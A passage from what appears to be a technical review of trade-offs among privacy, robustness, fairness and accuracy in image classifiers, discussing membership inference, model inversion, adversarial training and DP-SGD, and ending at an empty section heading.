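Defences act on memorisation in different ways. Differential privacy reduces it, while watermarking, one of the ways to prove theft, relies on it. To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give odd answers to a few secret images, which is technically a backdoor, and later checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. Removing outliers from the training data takes out harmful images, but it also lowers accuracy by taking out rare images that the model needs to memorise.

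Duddu, Szyller and Asokan predict a defence's side effects by listing factors that influence overfitting or memorisation and recording how each factor relates to every defence and every risk. If a defence increases a factor that makes an attack easier, it should also increase the risk of that attack. They used this method to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and confirmed both in experiments.

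The method does not always give a clear answer, as four of the factors they list for adversarial training and membership inference show.

| Factor | Relation to adversarial training | Relation to membership inference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the model's behaviour on training images and others | Training increases it | Makes the attack easier | More leakage |
| Size of the model | Training works better on large models | Large models leak more | More leakage |
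| Reliance on stable features | Training increases it | Makes the attack harder | Less leakage |
| Distance of training images from the boundary between classes | Training increases it | Makes the attack harder | Less leakage |

Stable features, unlike shortcuts, continue to predict the class when conditions change. Two factors suggest more leakage and two suggest less, so applying the framework requires a judgement about which dominate. The studies that Duddu, Szyller and Asokan cite found more leakage, which fits the upper half of the table. But because the framework can accommodate either result, it is easier to apply after an experiment than before it. Some evidence on adversarial training and privacy also does not fit the memorisation account. The two confirmed predictions support the framework, though they are a small sample of the 56 combinations.

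### Do the goals themselves conflict?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that trade-offs come from the goals themselves, not from how models learn. They describe each dimension as an invariance, a requirement that the model's behaviour stay the same when something else changes. For fairness, the change is in a person's sex or race; for privacy, it is the addition or removal of one training record; and for robustness, it is a change in the environment. A model can gain accuracy by using any pattern that predicts the answer, including patterns that one of these requirements forbids. They argue that trade-offs become unavoidable when the goals require stability under conflicting sets of changes.

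Fairness, privacy and robustness, defined as invariance to these three changes, can always coexist, since a model that answers "dog" to every image satisfies all three. Satisfying them together becomes difficult when the model must also be accurate, because each invariance removes information it could have used. The size of the trade-off depends on how much useful information remains under all three requirements, which varies by task.

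Their remedy is a causal model, a diagram of which things influence which. A developer can then block only the objectionable influences instead of every statistical association. They illustrate this with invented data about whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason for a prediction. It also affects the type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair substitute for age. Each hospital's equipment leaves traces in the data that help predict the outcome there but not elsewhere.

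A standard fairness penalty weakened every influence of age, including the one through laboratory results, and accuracy dropped substantially. Adding privacy noise to all the data also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer the insurance type from other features. A model that used the causal diagram to discard the objectionable variables did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method used only partial causal knowledge and training data from several hospitals. It came second overall and did best in a hospital outside the training data.

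This is a clear illustration but weak evidence. Binkyte and colleagues wrote the equations that produced the data, so the diagram was certain to be right. A model scores well on their fairness measure if it ignores insurance type, on their privacy measure if it doesn't reveal insurance type, and on their explainability measure if it uses only the approved variables. A model that discards insurance type and the other unapproved variables will therefore do well on all three. They acknowledge that the example is a proof of concept and that it won "by design".

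Images pose a further problem because no pixel stands for "grass" or "skin tone" the way a column in a hospital record stands for insurance type. A developer has to extract such variables before drawing any diagram. Binkyte and colleagues cite a proof that this extraction is impossible from observed data without further assumptions. They therefore expect large models to rely on indirect methods, such as training on data from many environments or on images with one thing changed. For instance, pasting cows onto beaches breaks the link between cows and grass without requiring a diagram. Such methods can fail if all the training environments share the same misleading pattern.

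They also concede that some conflicts will remain. Stronger privacy often makes a model less useful, and people may object to a model using a characteristic even when that characteristic causes the outcome. A causal diagram can show which influence people disagree about, but it can't show who is right.

The two accounts agree that models relying on stable features should generalise better and leak less about individual training records. Binkyte and colleagues cite work in which causal models resisted membership inference better and needed less noise for privacy. But the map by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan gives two reasons for caution. Adversarial training increases reliance on stable features, yet studies found that it made membership inference easier. Stable features also make it easier for an attacker to infer general properties of the training set, such as the share of women in it, because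 the model may have learned to use those properties. A causal model could therefore protect individual records while revealing more about the training set as a whole.

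## Accuracy and adversarial robustness

In the matched ImageNet models that Hesse and colleagues compared, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. That loss could be a fault of current training methods, or it could be unavoidable in any robust model. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that it is unavoidable, using a proof on an artificial task. Researchers still dispute how far the proof applies to photographs.

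### The proof

The task is to tell two equally common classes, +1 and −1, apart using a list of numbers called features. With 901 features, the argument runs as follows:

1. One strong feature equals the correct class with probability 0.95 and the wrong class otherwise.
2. Each of 900 weak features is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1, so the sign of a single weak feature is right only 54% of the time.
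3. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 0.033, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.
4. An attacker may change every feature by up to 0.2. Shifting each weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class moves the mean from 0.1 to −0.1, and the same classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time.
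5. A change of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

The theorem limits every other classifier too. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

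The limit comes from inputs on which the strong feature contradicts the weak ones. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, and the classifier has to follow the weak features to get these right. After the attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong on 95% of inputs. These attacked inputs look exactly like the contradictory clean ones, but the correct answer is the opposite. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the contradictory clean inputs, since 1% is a fifth of 5%. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the contradictory attacked ones, which is 19% of all attacked inputs. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the probabilities.

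The proof depends mainly on the attacker's budget, which must be at least twice the weak features' mean so that the attacker can make one class's weak features look exactly like the other's. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the averaging classifier would still classify 93.3% of attacked inputs correctly. The proof also requires the strong feature to be imperfect, since a perfect one would make the weak features unnecessary.

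For photographs, the equivalent premise is that a change of 8/255 can make all the fine patterns in a cat picture look like those of a dog, and that outlines and other robust patterns are not enough for the highest accuracy. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is good evidence that useful fine patterns exist, but nobody has established that the robust patterns are not enough.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training and fell to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The theory predicts this decline, but an imperfect training method could also produce it.

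### Are real classes far enough apart?

The classes in the artificial task overlap, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) object in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that those in real image sets do not. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest image of a different class. The smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, or 54 brightness steps, while adversarial changes are usually limited to 0.031, or eight steps. The classes in three other image sets were also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

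Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to every change up to r. This classifier assigns an image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A change smaller than r leaves the image within r of its own class and more than r from any other. For CIFAR-10, the required separation is 0.062 and the actual separation is 3.4 times that, so they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent.

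The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the images in a collection to all possible images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances do not imply perfect results on the whole distribution, and the artificial task suggests that the problem is serious. Two random examples of opposite classes in that task differ by a random amount in each of the 900 weak features, and at least one of these differences is nearly always large. Among 50,000 random examples, the closest such pair would typically be about 3.2 apart, eight times the 0.4 that a budget of 0.2 requires. The artificial data would therefore pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though no classifier for them can be both highly accurate and robust. Photographs have far more structure than random numbers, so their classes may well be separate, but distances between sampled images cannot establish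 this.

### Why trained models fall short

If an accurate and robust classifier does exist, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that training fails to find it for lack of data. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its clean training images and about 93% under a ten-step attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but it lost much of its robustness on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of their most robust CIFAR-10 network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy.

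*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes an artificial task on which the gap shrinks as the training set grows. Robust self-training mostly removes the gap. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains that this method trains an ordinary model on labelled images, uses it to label many more, and then trains a robust model on both sets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. An earlier result from Tsipras and colleagues seems to contradict this. On handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. But their experiments stopped at the size of the standard training sets, which may still be far too small.

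Another explanation is that networks have too little capacity. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network of moderate size can fit N training images of d dimensions robustly, with a number of weights roughly proportional to N times d. But robustness on new images can require a size that grows exponentially with d, even if the classes are well separated. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so such a network would be impossible to build. If the images vary in only k dimensions, the size grows exponentially with k instead. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs of one class vary in about 20 dimensions. If the required size doubled with each dimension, 20 dimensions would multiply it by about a million, which is very large but conceivable.

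Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the most robust classifier with the most accurate one without limiting capacity. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the boundary between two classes moves by at most a constant times ε if it is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. This is reassuring for small budgets, but little can be inferred from it about accuracy on images. In the artificial task, for example, moving the averaging classifier's boundary by 0.2 per feature would misclassify nearly all of one class. The guarantee for finite training sets also requires more than (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, which for CIFAR-10 is a number with almost 7,000 digits. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

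Ambiguous labels could make some loss of clean accuracy unavoidable in adversarial training. If two classes overlap, some images could belong to either, and the classifier that is most accurate on clean images may not be the most accurate under attack. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that for overlapping Gaussian classes, except in one special case, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Label ambiguity can explain very little of the gap on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary model agrees with the labels on 99.5% of test images. It may matter more on ImageNet, where the best ordinary model reaches 91%.

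The perturbation budget may also be too large. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best model got wrong and judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the model and most of the human participants made the same wrong choice. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. In preliminary results, attacks during training also produced such images. Training on them teaches a model wrong labels, which could lower its clean accuracy too. The study had only three human participants, all from the research team, plus GPT-4.

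### Measuring the gap

Papers on robust models rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored. In July 2026, Bunzel made the comparison for the 186 RobustBench models. The table shows how many points lower their clean accuracy is, on average, than that of various ordinary models.

| Test set and budget | Clean accuracy of robust models | Below the best ordinary model | Below the median ordinary model | Below the same or a similar architecture | Below exactly the same architecture |
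|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

The accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary model ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points, while the gap to an ordinarily trained model with the same architecture ranges from 4.0 to 14.0. The first gap also reflects advances in ordinary image classification that robust models have not adopted. On CIFAR-100, for example, the best ordinary model reaches 96.1%, but many robust models use WideResNet-28-10, which reaches only 80.8% with ordinary training, so more than 15 points of their shortfall are unrelated to robustness. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model, CoCa, reaches 91% after pretraining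 on billions of images, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra training data.

The same-architecture comparison is better evidence of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The ordinary ImageNet scores come from the original training recipes, not the improved ones now available, so the true reduction may be larger. Where an architecture had no ordinary score, Bunzel used the score of a similar one, and this seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. The leading robust model there has 75.1% clean accuracy and is reportedly 20.2 points below its match, which implies a baseline of 95.3%. Bunzel gives that same score for the substitute architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. The average reduction of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 points from ten exact matches is more believable.

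Some of the figure captions are also unreliable. One says no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%.

All the robust models date from 2018 to 2024, and they improved considerably over that period, which the average does not show. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Among the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at the ℓ∞ budget, the gap to the best ordinary model is 5.9 points, about half the average gap for the whole ranking.

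### What narrows the gap

Generated training images have helped most. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report CIFAR-10 results for different numbers of diffusion-generated images. They also tested their own addition, which trains the classifier to give attacked images internal features similar to those the diffusion model computes for the originals. The table includes Bartoldson and colleagues' best model for comparison. ViT-B/2 is a transformer, and the other models are WideResNets of different sizes.

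| Model | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, diffusion features | 20 million | 93.2% | 67.9% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/2, diffusion features | 50 million | 95.1% | 72.0% |
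| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

In Huang and colleagues' results, clean and robust accuracy rise together as the number of images grows, which suggests that the earlier models had not reached a fixed limit. The diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, so the improvement did not require new photographs. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% clean accuracy, less than three points above the best robust version. Generated images might improve the ordinary model too, which would widen the gap again.

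With four million generated images, the same two techniques raised one ImageNet model's accuracy from 71.9% to 76.3% on clean images and from 49.4% to 56.4% under attack.

Scale also improves robust accuracy if developers divide the computation well between model size and training data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with good generated images, the model and the training set should grow at about the same rate. Following this rule, they trained a model with 79 million weights that beat an earlier one with 267 million by about one point of robust accuracy, using the same amount of computation. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, but this prediction does not cover clean accuracy.

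*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a more optimistic scaling estimate, based on tests of 36 vision models. Ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2 points, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4. But the attacks were random changes, masks and corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C. Adversarial robustness usually means resistance to the worst change within a perturbation budget, so the estimate is only weak evidence about it.

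A developer can also combine an ordinary classifier with a robust one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of the two models' outputs. This works because robust models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the ordinary model's answer has a weight of 0.4 and the robust model's probabilities have a weight of 0.6. On a clean picture of a cat, the ordinary model answers "cat", while the robust one gives 0.45 to "dog" and 0.40 to "cat". The combined scores are 0.64 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog". An attack then makes the ordinary model answer "dog", but the robust one gives 0.90 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog". The combined answer is still "cat", with a score of 0.54 against 0.43 for "dog".

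Bai and colleagues strengthen this effect by adjusting the robust model's confidence, which needs only three extra parameters and no retraining. On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust model and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. It reached 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.5% and 58.5% on ImageNet. The method uses only the ordinary model's top answer, which blocks gradients, so they designed attacks to get around this. The main drawback is that the method runs two models on every image.

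### A side effect that is shrinking

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy when the architecture stays the same, and larger perturbation budgets lower it further. However, accuracy and robustness rise together across Hesse and colleagues' 326 models, and no one has proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues is correct, but its main premise remains untested on real images. Better training has also greatly reduced the loss of accuracy.

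A small part of the loss of accuracy may still be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If the last few points of the 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 depend on such patterns, a robust model will lose those points.

Even so, Huang and colleagues' best model is only 4.4 points less accurate on this test's clean images than the best ordinary model, which an attacker can probably fool almost every time. If all mistakes are equally serious, the robust model is the better choice once attackers alter more than about 6% of the images.

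## Adversarial robustness and privacy

Adversarial training can weaken privacy as well as lower accuracy on unaltered images. It fits a model to many slightly altered versions of each training image, which gives that image more influence on the trained model. This may make it easier for an outsider to tell that the image was in the training set.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compares membership inference against models trained ordinarily and models trained with six robust methods. Three of the methods were versions of adversarial training, and three produced models for which a program can prove that small changes to an image leave the prediction unchanged. On a set of 2,414 photographs of 38 faces, all six made membership inference easier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the attacker was right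 55.9% of the time against the ordinary model and up to 76.1% against a robust one. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, where they tested only the three versions of adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy rose from 57.4% to as much as 75.7%. The difference between the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates was therefore up to about 3.5 times as large.

### A neighbourhood around each training image

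Developers want a model to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of every image, but training can enforce this only around the training images. An attacker can use this difference to identify training images. In one of Song and colleagues' attacks, the attacker makes a small adversarial change to a candidate image, submits the result and concludes that the image was in the training set if the model stays confident in the correct class. The attacker needs to know only roughly how large a change the developer trained the model to resist.

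The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one adversarial training method at three budgets. Robust accuracy is measured at the budget used in training.

| Budget in training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

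Song and colleagues measured the influence of single images directly by removing ten training images at a time, retraining the model and checking how its confidence on those ten changed. Across 60 images, the changes were larger for the robust model than for the ordinary one. The sample is small, but the result supports their explanation.

On pictures of clothing, the three provable methods made membership inference harder. The models trained with them had less than 90% accuracy on the training set, and a model that fits its training images poorly leaks little information about them.

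Robustness and privacy can also improve together. Song and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the model's outputs for attacked and clean images statistically similar. On the face photographs, this raised robust accuracy on test images from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered the privacy attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. The robust model still leaked more than the ordinary one, and they left open whether robustness and privacy fundamentally conflict.

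### More training data

If the leak comes from robustness that fails to carry over to new images, more training images should reduce it. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, found that they do for both ordinary and robust models. But on CIFAR-10 the risk fell faster for ordinary models, so the extra risk from adversarial training grew. With only 200 to 500 training images, the robust models were more private.

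An artificial task helps explain this. Suppose each feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier decides how to use a feature from its average over the training examples, after reversing the sign for the second class. Ordinary training only needs this average to be positive. Robust training with a budget of 0.5 needs it to exceed 0.5, because an attacker can lower the feature by that much. With ten training examples, the average falls below 0 only 0.08% of the time, but below 0.5 about 5.7% of the time. The robust classifier therefore depends much more on which examples are in the training set.

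Hayes also proves that robust training can leak less than ordinary training on this task, for instance when the budget is twice the feature's average. A budget that large can make a typical example of one class look like the other, so the proof gives little reason to expect a useful robust model to leak less than an ordinary one.

*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020) proves a differential privacy guarantee for adversarial training. The guarantee weakens as adversarial training enlarges the biggest gradients, the ones DP-SGD clips. A weaker guarantee does not prove that more information leaks, but the paper's membership inference experiments also suggested more leakage. The theory treats the natural randomness of training as if it were deliberately added noise, so a hospital could not rely on this guarantee as it could on DP-SGD's.

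### Retests with the likelihood-ratio attack

Both Song and colleagues and Hayes reported average accuracy, which can hide the people most at risk. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the comparison with LiRA in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*. They found that the older attacks were worse at recognising the most strongly memorised training images than the weakly memorised ones. Adversarial training still increased leakage over ordinary training, but among adversarially trained models, greater robustness did not necessarily mean more leakage.

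The results in *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) fit that finding. Luo and Li compared two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the standard min-max method and TRADES. They also tested their own addition, DeMem, which penalises the variance of the losses in each batch and is meant to limit memorisation of unusual images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
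|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 81.3% | 36.0% | 20.3% |
| Standard, with DeMem | 80.1% | 35.0% | 12.4% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 44.4% | 12.1% |
| TRADES, with DeMem | 80.8% | 42.9% | 8.5% |

TRADES without DeMem is more robust than the standard method and leaks about 40% less. Adding DeMem lowers leakage further but slightly reduces robustness, and it offers no formal guarantee.

Luo and Li give no LiRA figure for an ordinary model. Carlini and colleagues identified 8.4% of members for an ordinary model, but with a different set-up. Some of the leakage from Luo and Li's models probably comes from overfitting, since each was trained on only about 30,000 images. A fairer test would take the measures against overfitting that Jebreel and Sánchez used on ordinary models and apply them to robust ones.

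### Inversion without memorisation

Model inversion reconstructs the likeness of a person in the training set. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026), Torp, Smith and Breuer tested this attack on models that recognise celebrities. The attacker has the model's weights and a separate generator that turns lists of numbers into realistic faces, and adjusts the numbers until the model classifies the face as the target with high confidence. A reconstruction succeeds if an independent recogniser also identifies the face as the target. Against an undefended network trained on 530 people, 88.2% of reconstructions succeeded.

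Developers of defences had generally assumed that this leak comes from too much dependence between the training images and the values inside the network. The standard measure of this dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion,

HSIC(X, Z) = ‖E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ‖²,

where X is an image, Z the output of a layer, and φ and ψ convert each into features. It is zero when X and Z are independent. Torp and colleagues found that the successful defences hardly changed it. One called TL-DMI, which trains only the later layers on the private photographs, cut successful reconstructions to 19.0% while the HSIC after the first block of layers stayed at about 72.

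They then retuned BiDO, a defence designed to reduce HSIC, until the measure fell to 2.2, 1.3 and 9.3 after the first three blocks. Reconstruction still succeeded 81.5% of the time. But HSIC rose back to 71.8 after the fourth block, whose output is computed from the third block's and so cannot contain more information about the image. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence against HSIC as a measure of information than against the theory behind it.

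Another experiment shuffled the labels, so that each "person" became a random mixture of faces. The network memorized 99.6% of these labels and classified only 0.1% of new images correctly, yet the attack failed. The average embedding distance between a reconstruction and the nearest training face rose from 0.77 to 1.25. This makes sense because inversion recovers what the images in a class have in common, and these had nothing in common.

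Torp and colleagues also deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The model was still 91.0% accurate, and 59.2% of reconstructions succeeded, compared with 63.4% for an undefended model of similar accuracy. Some theoretical bounds imply unlimited protection for the deleted pixels, but they assume that the attacker has no outside knowledge. The generator violates that assumption because it already contains a great deal of information about faces. The remaining 2.2% is also about 1,100 pixels, as many as in a 33 × 33 thumbnail, which can be enough to recognise somebody.

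### Leakage and robust accuracy

Torp and colleagues propose that inversion succeeds when a model relies on robust features, such as the shape of a nose, and fails when it relies on non-robust ones, which predict who the person is but mean nothing to a human. To test this, they measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The table gives results for one network design.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Successful reconstructions | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.0005 |
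|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| NegLS | 90.6% | 16.0% | 76.9% |

Leakage falls along with robust accuracy for BiDO, TL-DMI and MID (which limits the information that reaches the final layer). Across 18 models, including undefended ones, a regression on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three small perturbation budgets predicted leakage with an R² of about 0.95 and an average error of four to five percentage points. Clean accuracy added almost nothing. Eighteen models is a small sample for fitting five coefficients, but the result held in all 56 versions of the analysis.

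The relationship does not hold for defences such as NegLS, which makes the model overconfident and so leaves the attack without useful gradients. These defences can be fragile. On a smaller network, a stronger attack succeeded against NegLS 93.2% of the time.

The practical loss of robustness is also less clear than the correlation suggests. At the usual budget of 8/255, every model, including the undefended ones, had a robust accuracy at or near zero, so the defences could hardly lower it. The three budgets in the regression are all smaller than one brightness step of 1/255. Robust accuracy at these budgets helps show which features a model uses, but it is a poor measure of security.

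### Training a model to use fragile patterns

If non-robust features protect against inversion, training a model to rely on them should help. Torp and colleagues call their method anti-adversarial training:

min_θ E [ L(f_θ(x), y) + λ · min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y′) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss. For the second term, the program picks a wrong person y′ at random, finds a tiny change δ to the image that moves the model's answer towards y′, and trains the model to answer y′ for the changed image. This teaches the model to follow the invisible pattern and ignore the visible face. The weight λ sets how strongly the second term affects training.

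They trained ten networks and randomly chose five to get the extra term. Successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. The version in their main results kept 93.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95.8% without a defence. But an attacker could cut its accuracy to 11.9% with changes of 0.00001, about a four-hundredth of a brightness step.

The random assignment is good evidence that the new term causes the protection, but weaker evidence of why, since the term might also make the model harder to search. All three attacks in the study follow gradients through the same kind of face generator, and an attack designed for this defence might do better. The evidence comes almost entirely from faces, apart from one test on dog breeds, and from attackers who have the model's weights. Unlike differential privacy, the method gives no formal guarantee.

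### Two properties called privacy

The network with shuffled labels resists inversion but should be extremely vulnerable to membership inference. An attacker who knows the shuffled label of a candidate image can check whether the model predicts that label. At the reported accuracies, this would identify 99.6% of training images and wrongly flag about 0.1% of other images. Torp and colleagues did not run this attack, but their training and test accuracies strongly suggest it would work.

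A model can also resist membership inference but be vulnerable to reconstruction. For example, a face model trained on thousands of photographs of each employee may depend too little on any one photograph for membership inference to work, but still learn each face well enough for an attacker to reconstruct it. A developer who reports that a model "preserves privacy" therefore has to say which attack it resists.

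This limits the conjecture by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan that overfitting and memorisation explain the side effects of defences. The conjecture still explains membership inference well, and the retraining experiment by Song and colleagues supports it. Inversion depends more on which patterns the model has learned. Adversarial training seems to make membership inference easier by increasing the influence of single images, and inversion easier by favouring features that look like the person. Torp and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which inversion attacks that had previously failed succeeded against adversarially trained models.

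### Does differential privacy make models easier to fool?

Differential privacy concerns changes to the training set, and adversarial robustness concerns changes to the test image. Neither implies the other. For example, a model trained only on public pictures perfectly protects all private ones, but it may be as easy to fool as any other model.

Song and colleagues tested a defence that adapts the mathematics of differential privacy to certify robustness by adding a layer of noise to the network. The defence protects predictions against changes to the input but does not keep the training data private, and it made membership inference easier.

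DP-SGD often makes models less robust. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) attributes this to clipping and noise, which slow training and leave less smooth boundaries between classes. It cites an experiment in which an attack's success rate rose from 19% with ordinary training to 95% with DP-SGD. It calls this a membership attack, but that appears to be a mistake, because the cited paper is about threats to robustness. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for the loss of robustness in small networks, where the noise can change the features they learn. It also cites work from 2024 in which DP-SGD made the loss surface less smooth, so restoring certified robustness required a specialised form of randomised smoothing.

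A 2023 analysis by Zhang and Bu, cited by Torp and colleagues, shows that differentially private models can also be robust.

### Combining the two

In principle, a program can combine DP-SGD with adversarial training. It can alter each training image using only that image and the current weights, then clip its gradient and add noise as usual. The altered image still counts as one record, so the privacy guarantee is unchanged. If the program uses several altered copies of an image, it must count them all towards that record. This takes a lot of computation, because adversarial training needs many extra gradient steps and DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each image. He and colleagues mention earlier algorithms with guarantees of both privacy and robustness, so the two kinds of guarantee are compatible.

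Accuracy is the harder problem. When Luo and Li added DP-SGD to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 38.6% and robust accuracy from 36.0% to 23.9%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 50.9% to 31.3% in their results table, but to 20.4% in their abstract.

Luo and Li's low accuracy came with almost no formal privacy protection. At their noise level of 0.05, a single training step that uses an image already implies an ε in the hundreds. However, De and colleagues reached 81.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with carefully tuned DP-SGD and no adversarial training. Luo and Li's results may therefore reflect tuning as much as any conflict between DP-SGD and adversarial training.

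## Fairness against robustness and privacy

Differentially private training and adversarial training both tend to lower accuracy. An average loss of two percentage points may be tolerable, but not if it falls almost entirely on one group of people.

### Why privacy noise can cost a small group more

DP-SGD clips large gradients before it adds noise. Rare kinds of images tend to have large gradients because the model has not yet learned them, so clipping removes more of their influence.

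Suppose a batch contains 95 images from a common group, with gradients of length 1, and 5 from a rare group, with gradients of length 10. Gradients within a group point in the same direction, and the two groups' directions are at right angles. The noise multiplier is 5. The table shows each group's contribution to the average gradient and the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction.

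| | Common group | Rare group | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Clipping limit of 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clipping limit of 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a limit of 1, the rare group loses nine-tenths of its influence. Its remaining influence is only as large as the noise, so about one step in six moves the model the wrong way for that group. Raising the limit to 10 restores the balance between the groups but makes the noise ten times as large. The rare group's signal is then no clearer than before, and the common group's is much less clear. More data helps both groups, because with 20 times as many images and batches 20 times as large, the same privacy guarantee requires a twentieth of the noise.

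*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* proves an upper limit on each group's error in a small network. The part of this limit due to privacy noise grows as the group's share of the data shrinks, as clipping removes more of its gradients, and as its distinguishing features get fainter. A large group with difficult images can therefore lose more accuracy than a small group with easy images.

### The first experiments

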